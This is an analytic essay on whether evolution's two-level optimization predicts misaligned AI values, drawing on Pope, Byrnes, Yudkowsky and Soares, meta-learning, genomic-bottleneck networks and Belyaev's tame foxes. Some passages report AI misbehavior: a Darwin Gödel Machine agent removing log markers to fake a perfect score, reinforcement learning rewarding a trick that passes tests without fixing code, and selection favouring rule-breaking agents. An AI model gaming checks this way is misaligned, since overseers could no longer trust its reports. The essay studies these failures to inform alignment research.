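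In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on the desired behavior alone had narrow effects. Developers have found some training that carries over much further, but they can't yet reliably predict which training will. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than the same information in chats. Until someone can explain this, developers have to test each new method in situations unlike those used in training, and they can only test the situations they think of.

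## Whether AI development has an outer loop of its own

Developers run an outer loop around training when they train a model, test it and then revise the training method. Natural selection also ran a loop around human learning, so the claim that AI training has only one level may depend on which processes one counts. Critics of Pope have proposed second levels above the weights, in developers' work, and below them, in what a trained model does with a single prompt.

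Pope supplied a checklist that helps to judge these proposals. It comes from a discussion of the *sharp left turn*, a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities that existing safety methods would not survive. Humans went through such a jump, in Pope's account, when culture began to preserve what brains learned. AI developers could repeat it for the same reasons only if they did three things:

- create an inner optimizer whose own objective leaves out human values;
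- give it something like billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer;
- let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

In the human case, the inner optimizer is the brain. It learns from prediction errors and inborn rewards, neither of which refers to inclusive fitness, and selection doesn't prevent a child from learning something that will leave her with fewer descendants. Pope's explanation of the jump also relies on death having erased nearly everything each brain had learned, which isn't on the list. Pope compares an AI project with these features to a car maker that uses landmines as hubcaps.

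The list describes a jump in abilities, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to wants. An inner process that isn't guided by the intended values, and that nobody corrects, could produce unintended wants whether it had ten times the power of the outer loop or a billion times. The imbalance matters for wants mainly because it makes corrections rare.

Pope suggests looking for an inner optimizer like evolution's by finding a part of the system that updates about a billion times as often as the explicit outer optimizer. The result depends on which two loops one compares. The second row below uses the figures given earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, and the text lengths in the last two rows are only examples.

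| Possible outer loop | What happens inside it | Steps inside |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | One human generation of learning | 1.2 billion brain updates |
| Developers revising their code | One large training run | 1 million weight updates on 15 trillion tokens |
| Gradient descent | The model reads one long text | 8,000 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | The model reasons about one problem | 10,000 tokens |

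Even a large training run falls about a thousandfold short of Pope's figure if we count updates, but exceeds it more than ten-thousandfold if we count tokens. Neither count is obviously right, because each weight update averages over millions of tokens, and a developer's choice of a new training method is deliberate, unlike a generation of selection. The other items on the list are easier to check.

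### Engineers in the place of evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared the genome to computer code in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). As in Pope's three-level scheme, learning during life corresponds to training. Natural selection has no counterpart in the comparison because engineers wrote the code.

Byrnes doubts that an automated search will ever replace engineers as the lead designer of learning algorithms. Automated search is good at producing algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to design. An image classifier fits this description, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture such things as the shapes and colors of trucks. But a learning algorithm may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so trying out many of them takes a lot of computing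 time, and it works by a few general principles that people can understand. Engineers likewise designed wing-flapping machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, rather than by testing many generations of machines and keeping the ones that flew best.

Putting engineers in charge doesn't determine what the trained system will want. Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems with or without an automated designer, and has no view on which route would be safer. In a later online discussion, Byrnes told a story about a designer called Ev, who lives on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to build humans with high inclusive fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and chooses their inborn drives. She makes pain unpleasant so that they avoid injury, and connects a sweetness detector on the tongue to a reward so that they eat sugary food. After some testing on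 the savannah, she lets them run for 100,000 years without intervening. Their descendants refuse to walk under ladders, satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors, and take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them.

Ev stands for AI programmers, and her long absence stands for a future in which AI systems invent technologies and act on their own judgment. In the story, a designer replaces blind selection and human history still has surprising results, so it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a competent designer would be enough to prevent them. It can't show how likely such surprises are, because Byrnes had Ev choose the same drives that evolution produced. A real designer might have chosen others, or come back after a century to change them.

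Ev also had less control than AI developers have. In the earlier notation, she set g, the rewards and the learning rule, but had to accept whatever environment E her humans grew up in. Developers set g, choose most of the training environment, and can change w directly. They lose control of the environment when a system starts to act unattended, but they still have more control than Ev did as long as they can retrain the system.

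Another critic of Pope compared natural selection to AI companies that try to produce helpful, honest and harmless systems, genes to training code, and brains to weights. Pope had attributed human drift to three peculiarities of natural selection: genes influence values only through rewards that have to guide learning in untested environments, each generation starts learning almost from scratch, and the inner loop is far more powerful than the outer one. In the critic's analogy, all three seemed to carry over, at least roughly. Changes to the code affect a model's values only through training, new models start from random weights, and the inner loop's advantage in optimization power appears to be growing.

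Pope concedes that each new model starts from random weights, but denies that much is lost as a result. Each new leading model uses several times as much computation as the last, so the discarded learning is small by comparison. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used a ninth as much computation as the new one, and reusing their learning perfectly would save about 11% of the new model's computation. If the factor is three, they used half as much. By contrast, each human brain did about as much learning as its parents' brains, so after a thousand generations the lost learning was about a thousand times what any living person had.

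This answers the worry about a sudden jump in abilities, but a fresh start also matters for values. A well-behaved model is only indirect evidence about its successor, which begins with different random weights and usually learns from different data. A fresh start also gives developers a chance to remove whatever caused an unwanted aim. Unlike natural selection, which had to start again with every birth, developers can also keep the old weights and train them further.

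Pope also points to how little computation developers use to search for better training methods. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that extensive tuning isn't feasible for very large training runs, so it predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Even a thousand trial runs, each using a thousandth of the final run's computation, would together use only as much as the final run. Pope doubts that all of the tuning for GPT-4 came to that much.

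But if training is the inner loop, this evidence supports the critic. A developer who puts nearly all its resources into training and few into choosing the method has the imbalance that Pope's list describes. Pope can reply that the imbalance caused problems in evolution because each brain's learning was lost, whereas a company trains one large model and keeps it. Much therefore depends on whether anyone supervises the training and what it aims at, and the comparison between code and genome is weakest on these points. The objective of text prediction leaves out human values, as the brain's objective leaves out fitness. Later training often includes them, because people score the model's replies by their own values. They can also stop the process whenever they dislike the result.

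### Competition between companies

One commenter on Pope's essay accepted the checklist and applied it to the whole AI field. Many groups start training runs with objectives that leave out human values, such as predicting text or doing well on a benchmark. Other groups copy the methods that win, and investors fund those methods. This competition is an outer loop with billions of times less optimization power than the training inside it. Some groups also pay little attention to safety, and even careful ones may not test a model thoroughly until its run is over.

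Pope replied that no developer will suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times as much computation as any earlier one, so this outer loop would not reproduce the human jump. The commenter called this a straw man, since a better algorithm could cause a jump without that increase. Pope agreed that other causes were more likely, but maintained that they would differ from the cause of the human jump.

Pope also pointed out that we should hope AI systems depart from what this outer loop selects, because a model that really cared about benchmark scores, funding or impressing its developers would probably be a bad one. That is true, but it offers little comfort. When people's wants departed from fitness, nobody was aiming for the wants they ended up with. A model that departs from benchmark performance could likewise end up with many different values, including ones people don't want it to have.

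Competition can influence a model's values even if no model has competing as a goal. Suppose two companies differ only in how much their training rewards agreeable answers, and users slightly prefer the more agreeable model. Its maker earns more and other companies copy its method, so the next generation of models is more agreeable across the industry, even if no single developer decided on this. But unlike genes, companies can read about the problem and change their methods before they lose customers.

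### Weights in the place of the genome

Other critics look for the second level inside a trained model. A language model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, but its activations do, and it can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In a reply to *My objections*, one critic compared training to an evolutionary history of many lifetimes, which now matter only through their effect on how the model interprets what it reads. The critic compared the current prompt to the model's present lifetime. On this view, two-level optimization is "still happening" in language models.

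Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, arrives at the same comparison by asking why training is so unlike human learning. Training takes far more text than any person could read. Teaching a model a new skill usually takes a large dataset and may erase an old skill. These properties would be strange in a learning process, but evolution has them too. It is slow, needs enormous amounts of experience and can lose old abilities. In-context learning is more like human learning because it happens as information arrives and can work from a handful of examples.

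If this comparison is right, the human case resembles deployment after all, and Pope's point that modern people are fresh learners loses its force. A deployed model starting a new conversation would be a fresh learner too. Its weights, like the genome, come from an earlier environment, while its context starts empty and fills with material from the present one.

The comparison is less convincing for wants than for learning speed. Buckman acknowledges that large language models have more parameters than human DNA could account for, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn baby. A baby has inborn rewards but few definite wants, and most of what it will care about depends on the next twenty years. A language model already has most of its dispositions before it reads a prompt. The prompt still has some influence. In Anthropic's tests, for instance, Claude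 Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. But a few thousand tokens add much less to a model's wants than childhood adds to a person's.

Training also supervises the inner process closely. When a model learns to predict text, backpropagation traces the loss at every position back to the weights, including the weights' effect through activations at earlier positions. Natural selection would have had to grade everything a person did from hour to hour and trace each grade back to the genes to do the same. Reading a text also has no separate reward that could leave out what the outer process measures.

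After deployment, nobody may be grading what the model does in a new context. If it behaves badly there, we can describe this as ordinary misgeneralization by a policy with fixed weights, and a second level of optimization adds little to the explanation.

The critic who proposed the comparison also noticed that it partly reverses the human order of learning. People learn to predict the world during their lives, whereas a language model does most of its predictive learning in the phase that corresponds to evolution. The critic expected this to make alignment harder, because the model's knowledge of the world and anything that works like a reward system would be mixed in the same weights. An engineer who wanted to adjust the model's drives could not look them up the way one can look up the reward function in a program.

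### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models may write thousands of words of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on whether the answer is right. In a later exchange under Pope's essay, a reader suggested that very long chains of thought on hard problems more or less satisfy Pope's three conditions. A score for the right answer leaves out human values, the model does a lot of work between scores, and there may be nobody checking it.

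Another participant answered that a chain of thought differs from an organism's life in two ways. Training can update the model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas natural selection could not encode an animal's experiences in its offspring's genes. The model also isn't reset after a long chain, so it keeps whatever representation of human values it had before.

The update rule shows how the contents get into the weights. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the change after one answer is:

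change in w = η × A × Σ ∇ log π_w(token | all earlier tokens)

A is how much better the answer scored than the model's average, and the sum runs over every token the model wrote, including its reasoning. Each term is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely in the same place. If A is positive, the model becomes more likely to reason in the same way. The solution itself therefore becomes more likely, whereas in Frank's simulation each generation had to find it afresh.

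Training carries what a model learns on one problem into the next, whereas in evolution children don't inherit their parents' memories. This can preserve good values from earlier training, but it can also build up bad habits faster. Suppose a model reasons its way to a trick that passes the tests without fixing the program. The update then reinforces the decision to cheat along with the rest of the reasoning. If the model restarted from its old weights after each problem, it would have to rediscover the trick every time.

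Developers could supervise the reasoning by penalizing objectionable steps as well as wrong answers. Many safety researchers advise against this, because the model may learn to take those steps without writing them down. The participant who answered the reader also thought it a bad idea, for reasons that don't depend on evolution. Developers who want to keep using the written reasoning as evidence therefore have a reason to leave it unsupervised, and unsupervised reasoning is one of the conditions on Pope's list.

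The participant also expected developers to move models away from reasoning in human language, since language isn't the best medium for every problem. Models would then pass numbers that people can't read from one step to the next. Training could still adjust the weights behind those steps, but supervisors would have little to examine except the results.

It also isn't clear what should count as a lifetime here. A single chain of thought is too short to form many lasting wants, and it begins with a mind that already has them. If a lifetime is all the chains in a training run, the learning accumulates in the weights from one chain to the next, so the training has only one level.

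### Methods designed with two levels

Some researchers have built both levels on purpose. In *meta-learning*, an outer process adjusts how an inner process learns. A well-known method called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, looks for starting weights θ from which a network can learn any of a range of tasks quickly. In its simplest form, the network takes one step of gradient descent on task i:

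w_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

The outer loop then changes the starting weights so that the loss *after* this step is lower, where the slope is taken with respect to θ and added up over the tasks:

θ ← θ − β × Σ ∇L_i(w_i)

The method discards each w_i after use, just as each brain is lost at death. Pope reports that the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, but that *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* later got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation, or none. Pope takes this as a sign that AI research has no use for a lopsided two-level process. A likely reason is that θ has as many numbers as w, so the outer loop, unlike evolution acting on a genome, can set every weight in advance and leave the inner loop little to do.

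MAML also lacks the feature that matters most for forming wants, which is a difference between the objectives of the two levels. Its inner step reduces the loss on a task, and its outer loop evaluates the result by the loss on the same task. In the reward searches of Singh and colleagues, the two levels had different objectives.

Byrnes regarded meta-learning as a way of tuning algorithms that people had designed, and knew of no case in which a more radical search had produced a leading result. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced such a result in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). Their outer process adjusted the learning rule used by a population of agents in many environments, and the resulting rule did better than hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. So automated search can design at least part of a learning algorithm.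 But the outer process evaluated rules by the rewards that the agents earned, and the agents learned from those same rewards, so the two levels had the same objective, as they do in MAML.

A more ambitious proposal comes from Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They complain that AI models learn essentially nothing after deployment, because human experts decide what data a model should learn from and how. In today's AI, they say, research teams play the part of evolution. They would like to replace much of this work with an automated outer loop:

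1. A set of parameters, φ, acts as a genome. It specifies one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides what each should learn from and when.
2. The agent lives in a simulated environment. Its two learning systems change with experience, while the controller stays fixed.
3. At the end of its life, a fitness function scores the agent, and the outer loop uses the score to improve φ.

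People would design only the environments and the fitness function. This is much closer to human evolution than anything else considered here. The agent learns from signals that its controller generates, which need not refer to the fitness function. The outer loop acts only at the end of a life, and the next agent starts from φ, without what its predecessor learned. To get systems that adapt as animals do, three prominent researchers propose copying most of the mechanisms behind evolution's failures, which Pope thought no sane developer would copy.

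Animals pursue proxies such as play and exploration, and the signals that drive these behaviors can stop matching the environment, as happens in addiction. Dupoux and colleagues warn that artificial agents with similar signals may have similar weaknesses, and suggest that people may need ways to audit the controller and intervene in it. Such intervention would remove the most worrying item on Pope's list.

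The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A whole life yields a single data point for the outer loop, so the method would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. That supports Pope's view that two-level methods are inefficient. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away, and list many partial methods that nobody has yet combined into one system.

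### AI agents that improve AI agents

A kind of outer loop that needs fewer resources is already in use. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, AI agents modify their own code, test the new versions and keep the successful ones for further changes. A more recent research agent, AIDE², also repeatedly rewrites its own code and evaluates the results. These loops keep the improvements they find, so they don't start again with every generation as evolution does. They also don't have to rely on random changes, since a language model can read the code and suggest a sensible one.

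Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, worked out how much difference this could make in a simple mathematical model. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions leads to offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction p of its members choose it. A lineage in which a fraction f choose it instead loses some growth every generation:

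loss = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

At the start, p has just changed from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Lo and Zhao simulated how many generations it takes for the population's loss to fall to 1% of its initial value:

| Kind of evolution | What offspring inherit | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The parent's inborn behavior | 145 |
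| Lamarckian | Behavior that the parent has improved by learning | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | Behavior improved by search and then by learning | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | The same, keeping the best variant | 3.9 |

The speeds depend on the numbers chosen, including the assumption that learning closes a tenth of the gap in each generation. The second model, in which the agents judge their variants by a mistaken target, matters more for values. If the evaluator treats 0.5 as the best fraction when it is really 0.6, the agents approach 0.5, and more variants only get them there sooner. By the formula, their loss falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and stays there, so about a quarter of the original loss remains while their measured performance keeps improving.

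The Darwin Gödel Machine is a real example. Researchers used markers in its logs to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. The outer loop was optimizing a faulty measure and could edit the checks, so this didn't require an inner learner with drives of its own.

In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because it depends on actual offspring and the few individuals with the right behavior outreproduce the rest. With the figures above, this correction takes about four times as long as ordinary Darwinian adaptation in the long run. An AI company can't count on a similar correction, because it may have no competing version of its model that already behaves correctly, and buyers may judge the versions by the same faulty measures. Lo and Zhao therefore want people to test improvements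 independently before keeping them, and to slow down if the tests can't keep up.

Developers can also use an outer loop to select for values directly, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did when they had AI agents search for training methods that reduce deception and flattery. Natural selection could act on what people wanted only through its effect on how many children they raised.

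## Whether a small genome made real friendliness more likely

Evolution could shape people's wants only through their genes, and this may have made real friendliness more likely. Many people really care about their friends, rather than just acting as if they do, and keep promises even when nobody could catch them breaking one. In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that natural selection produced such people partly because a genome can hold so few instructions. Gradient descent has plenty of room, so if they are right, this difference between evolution and AI training makes good values less likely in AI.

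### From 750 megabytes to honest people

A human genome can hold six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. A common estimate for the brain's synapses is 10¹⁴ bits, nearly 17,000 times as much, and *Lost in translation* calls even that conservative. Genes therefore can't specify every connection in the brain.

Suppose that the members of a group shun anyone they take for a liar. Genes could help a person do well there by supplying a detailed guide to which lies are safe, or by building someone who dislikes lying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the guide would not fit, so selection built people who care about honesty, at least some of the time. Their argument combines measurements with a good deal of conjecture:

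| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Human ancestors did better if others saw them as friendly and honest. | Plausible, but biologists are still exploring how friendship evolved |
| The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. | Measured |
| It is also too small for a complete guide to lying. | Conjecture; nobody knows how long the guide would be |
| Genes for real friendliness were a simpler solution, so selection found them. | Conjecture |
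| A large network can store a vast number of conversational patterns. | Well supported |
| Gradient descent would therefore be less likely to produce real friendliness, even in the environment of early humans. | Conjecture |

The claim about the guide is weaker than the human genome's size of 750 megabytes suggests, since that much plain text would fill more than a thousand long novels. The speed of selection may be a tighter limit. At one bit per generation, selection would have added less than 40 kilobytes in the roughly six million years since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

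Genes build a brain that learns, so they didn't have to contain a guide to lying. Children find out from experience which lies work. A selfish learner who wanted only food, comfort and status might need fewer genes than one who also cared about friends, so pressure toward a small genome doesn't obviously favor friendliness.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second explanation that partly answers this. Human ancestors had to seem honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. A dislike of lying would have protected them from serious mistakes, much as a dislike of pain protects a child who can't foresee the consequences of an injury. This explanation depends on the order in which abilities appeared and would hold even if the genome were much larger.

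Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing how people lie, and when they get away with it, before developers train them to be honest. Learning this doesn't make a model dishonest. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a system can predict what drunk or friendly people say without becoming drunk or friendly itself. But a model that already knows how to lie doesn't need honesty as a substitute for that skill.

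In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss how networks might use their extra room. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each performing about four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 sequential steps before producing a token. Their "wild guess" is that models of 2024 made up for this shallowness by remembering an enormous number of patterns, including patterns of conduct. They thought this description already fitted the models of 2025 less well, and reasoning models get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Even if the guess is right, the remembered patterns could be honest ones.

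### What a preference for simplicity would do

A search process has a *simplicity bias* if it tends to find simple solutions when complicated ones would score equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection has a much stronger simplicity bias than gradient descent, though they grant that gradient descent has some.

Pope had already answered a version of this claim that Yudkowsky made in a podcast interview. Pope says that gradient descent has a very strong simplicity bias, and he has no strong expectation about whether a network trained by gradient descent or one trained by evolution would learn the simpler function. Human evolution instead adjusted a genome that sets up a learner, and Pope thinks this probably makes it invalid to compare the two processes on simplicity.

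The last objection seems right to me as a matter of structure: a short genome doesn't imply a simple mind.

A rule as short as "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbors" can specify a grid of any size, and a brain that grew from simple rules can still learn very complicated habits of tact and evasion. A network with spare capacity also won't necessarily use it to learn separate patterns. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, the model had plenty of capacity to learn a habit confined to code, but it acquired something more like a general character.

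A formula makes it easier to see when the size of a genome would matter. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, describe the search for a good small genome as an attempt to minimize:

J = E + γ × H

E is the error that the resulting network makes before it has learned anything, H is the size of the genome, and γ is the penalty for each additional bit. An example with invented numbers illustrates the small-genome argument. If a dislike of lying takes 1,000 bits and a guide to which lies are safe takes a million, the guide might make E lower by 0.02 because its owner gains from lies that an honest person wouldn't tell. That reduction outweighs the penalty for the guide's extra bits only if γ is below about 0.00000002 per bit. If γ is higher, the process will produce honesty instead.

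If training never rewards a lie, however, the guide doesn't reduce E at all, and honesty wins under any penalty above zero. The argument therefore applies to training that sometimes rewards lies, as real training does because the people and programs that score a model's answers miss some lies. A large network can learn exactly which lies its raters miss, whereas a small genome would have to leave out such details. It would also have to leave out details that the designer wanted, such as when an honest assistant should keep a confidence.

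This is in some tension with Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the squirrel, which hoards nuts from a bare compulsion because that was the easiest mechanism for evolution to find. They expect gradient descent to settle on easy mechanisms too. Both expectations can be correct if gradient descent has a moderate simplicity bias. But a weaker bias gives less reason to expect crude proxies and makes a network more likely to learn a complicated aim accurately, whether or not that aim is the intended one.

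### Networks grown from an artificial genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used the term *genomic bottleneck* for the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain in a 2019 critique of pure learning. Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues later tested what such a bottleneck does to artificial networks. In their experiments, a small network acts as the genome of a larger one. Every neuron in the larger network has a label of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate all the connection strengths without storing each one.

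The researchers alternated between the two networks. They trained the large one on its task for a while, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and then used the small one's approximation as the large one's new starting point. After many repetitions, they measured how well the large network performed straight from its "genome", before any further training:

| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
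|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% correct, against about 98% for a fully trained network |
| The same | 1,038 times | 79% correct |
| Recognizing objects in small color photographs | 92 times | 76% correct, against 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3,500 times | Close to that of a trained network |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9 times | Close to that of a trained network |

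Random guessing would get 10% on either recognition task. So a small genome can hold a surprising amount of skill, which is a reason to be cautious about calling any behavior too complicated for one.

Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would keep what was generally useful and discard the rest. The results on new tasks were mixed. A network that started from the digit-recognition genome learned to recognize clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random weights. But the genome for photographs was as good a starting point for reading house numbers as the full set of trained weights, despite being 92 times smaller. When only the first layer was transferred, the genome was better than the trained weights, reaching 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, apparently because they had specialized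 in the original photographs.

The cheetah experiment is the most relevant to friendliness. Simulated cheetahs were rewarded for moving forward quickly without using much force. Those trained without compression often earned the reward in odd ways, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs, while those grown from a compressed genome ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both kinds did badly at first. The compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts, but the others took much longer because they first had to unlearn their odd movements.

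This is the best experimental support for the idea that a bottleneck favors genuine behavior over a trick that earns the same reward, but running is very different from honesty. The cheetah's genome was only about five times smaller than its network, and ordinary running happened to be the solution that compressed well. Nobody has shown that caring about a friend compresses better than exploiting one.

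The experiment also shows that a bottleneck doesn't require natural selection. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both the genome and the network because it was faster. If narrow bottlenecks turn out to favor good dispositions, developers could build them into training, and the advantage wouldn't be unique to evolution.

### Foxes bred for tameness

Small genomes have not made most animals friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, noting that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs so that they can have more of their own. A lion's genome is about as small as a human's, and it is also far too small to specify the lion's brain in full. A small genome is therefore not enough to produce friendliness. Much depends on what selection rewards, which breeders can change without changing the genome's size.

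In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the procedure. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, starting when the pups were one month old, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenters also tested pups in an enclosure where they could approach either a person or another pup. They scored each fox for tameness at seven or eight months and chose which foxes to breed by that score alone. In later years, they typically let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed.

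The experimenters didn't train the foxes, and most of the animals lived in cages with only brief human contact. In the sixth generation some pups began to whimper for attention and to lick people as dogs do. The team added a new top class for them, the "domesticated elite", whose share grew as follows:

| Generation | Share of elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |
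| 58 | About 70% |

The first and last figures come from Trut's later account, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. The share apparently stopped rising after the first 35 generations, possibly because genes explained only about 35% of the variation in how the foxes defended themselves against people.

Trut's group also bred a second line of foxes for aggression toward people, which became vicious. To check that the difference was genetic, the researchers moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, and the pups took after their genetic mothers. One aggressive female growled at her tame foster pups for running to greet people, and threw them back into the nest. The same species, with a genome of the same size, produced opposite dispositions when breeders selected for opposite behavior.

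Selection still had to work through development and learning. The breeders could not directly make a fox love humans, so they chose the foxes that turned out tame. Part of what changed was how long a pup had to learn to be friendly. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at about six weeks, but the tame pups began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people.

The foxes became friendly to people but not friendly in general. In group tests, tame pups snarled fiercely at one another while competing for a handler's attention. Trut lived for several months with a tame fox called Pushinka, who followed her around and lay at her feet. One evening Pushinka ran at a night guard and barked like a guard dog. Trut took this as a sign of loyalty, but it was also aggression toward a human, in a situation the breeding tests had never included.

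### What the foxes were like at the start

Belyaev's foxes descended from farm stock that was already unusually friendly, so the popular story that ten generations turned wild foxes into pets is wrong. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows a fur-trade promoter holding one of these foxes in his arms, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Belyaev then picked exceptionally calm animals from their descendants. Trut did say in her 1999 account that the founders were tamer than wild foxes.

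Lord and colleagues attribute the rapid change to selection on variation already present in the population. They also warn that in such a small population, chance alone could produce large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred and he gave up.

Most of the dispute concerns the floppy ears and piebald coats that Belyaev considered by-products of tameness. Lord and colleagues found that most of these traits had appeared in Canada before the experiment began. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* is consistent with this finding, since it measured larger differences between the skulls of wild and farmed foxes than between those of the two farmed groups. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the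 foxes' origins but argues that the critics' criteria for such by-products are too restrictive.

Lord and colleagues still accept that the selected foxes have heritable differences in social development. But their history of the foxes shows that the breeders began with animals that already had some of the desired disposition. Developers who start from a pretrained model are in a similar position, because the model can already imitate kind and honest people.

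### Breeding as a comparison for AI training

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, that animal breeding is a better analogy for machine learning than natural selection, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. Christiano thinks people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behavior. If the friendliest and smartest of them kept running the breeding program carefully, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond today's human level.

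In 2026 another critic of Yudkowsky and Soares developed the comparison between breeding and AI training at length. Breeders choose the conditions in which animals live and the behavior that earns them offspring, as developers choose training data and rewards. Breeders wanted good companions and mostly got them, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure because they don't maximize their inclusive fitness. The critic argues that an AI should likewise be judged by whether it has the disposition its reward was meant to encourage, not by whether it wants to maximize that reward.

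The critic thinks gradient descent should do better than breeding, because it adjusts every weight toward the goal instead of relying on lucky mutations, and because a language model can represent what its developers want, which a dog's genome can't. Learning in the human brain also makes fine adjustments, but nobody chose the brain's rewards, and they sometimes reinforce cruelty or cheating. Breeding is closer to AI training in that one respect, because breeders choose which traits to select.

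The foxes help separate the effect of the selection target from the effect of the number of levels. Breeding has both the two levels and the sparse feedback that critics blame for the drift of human values. By Kimura's formula, keeping one male in twenty and one female in five yields at most 4.3 bits per generation for males and 2.3 for females. The breeders still got roughly the disposition they selected for. Two levels and sparse feedback therefore don't prevent an outer process from instilling a disposition that the animals can have and the selector can observe. Tameness met both conditions, but a desire for inclusive fitness met neither, since no ancestral human had the concept.

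One-level optimization also needs a good test. Langosco and colleagues chose their target, the coin, and trained the network's weights directly, yet their agents learned to run to the right because nothing in training separated that aim from reaching the coin. The fox breeders' enclosure test did separate some aims, because a pup that was merely calm had no reason to choose a person over another pup.

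When people choose what selection rewards, their mistakes also affect the result. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) take the kind of selection model that Lo and Zhao used and apply it to copies of an AI agent that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. Here too, the fastest-growing population divides its choices in the same proportions as the environment's rewards. The share of copies that break the rule in that population is zero if evaluators never reward breaking it, and 1% if they mistakenly reward it in 1% of generations. In a test environment that checks only whether the task is finished, selection favors agents that always put the task first. Selection can therefore produce bad conduct as effectively as good conduct if the environment is badly designed. Brennan and colleagues also find that later training in such an environment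 can undo what agents learned from people, although this takes longer if the agents spent longer learning from people.

Dogs illustrate a different gap between the selection target and what people would want. The critic who proposed the comparison doubts that a superintelligent dog would necessarily be safe. It might replace humans with owners who would play with it more and love it more deeply. Breeders selected for good household behavior, and many different desires could produce that behavior in an animal with a dog's abilities.

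A fox also can't work out what the breeder is testing for, but a person could, and one who wanted children might pretend to be friendly until the test was over. If Yudkowsky and Soares's small-genome argument is right, a breeding program for humans would have some protection against this, because genes for real friendliness would be easier to find than genes for a convincing and selective imitation. A developer who selects among large networks would have less of that protection and would need tests that can distinguish real friendliness from imitation.

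## Whether an explanation particular to evolution cancels the evidence

Breeding experiments and trained networks provide direct evidence about what selection and training produce, and Pope doubts that human history adds anything to it. Pope's rule is that if we understand the mechanism behind an event in human evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. Pope states this rule for the sudden growth of human abilities but applies the same reasoning to what humans want. By that reasoning, if two-level optimization is enough to explain why people don't pursue inclusive fitness, the fact that they don't is no reason to expect the same of AI.

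### The car maker with landmines for hubcaps

Pope illustrates the rule with a story about engineers whose prototype cars can't yet carry as much as one strong person. Somebody warns them that more powerful versions will tend to burst into flames, although no prototype has ever done so. The warning is based on an earlier company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes exploded. The engineers find that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps. Those explosions are therefore not evidence that cars with ordinary hubcaps will explode.

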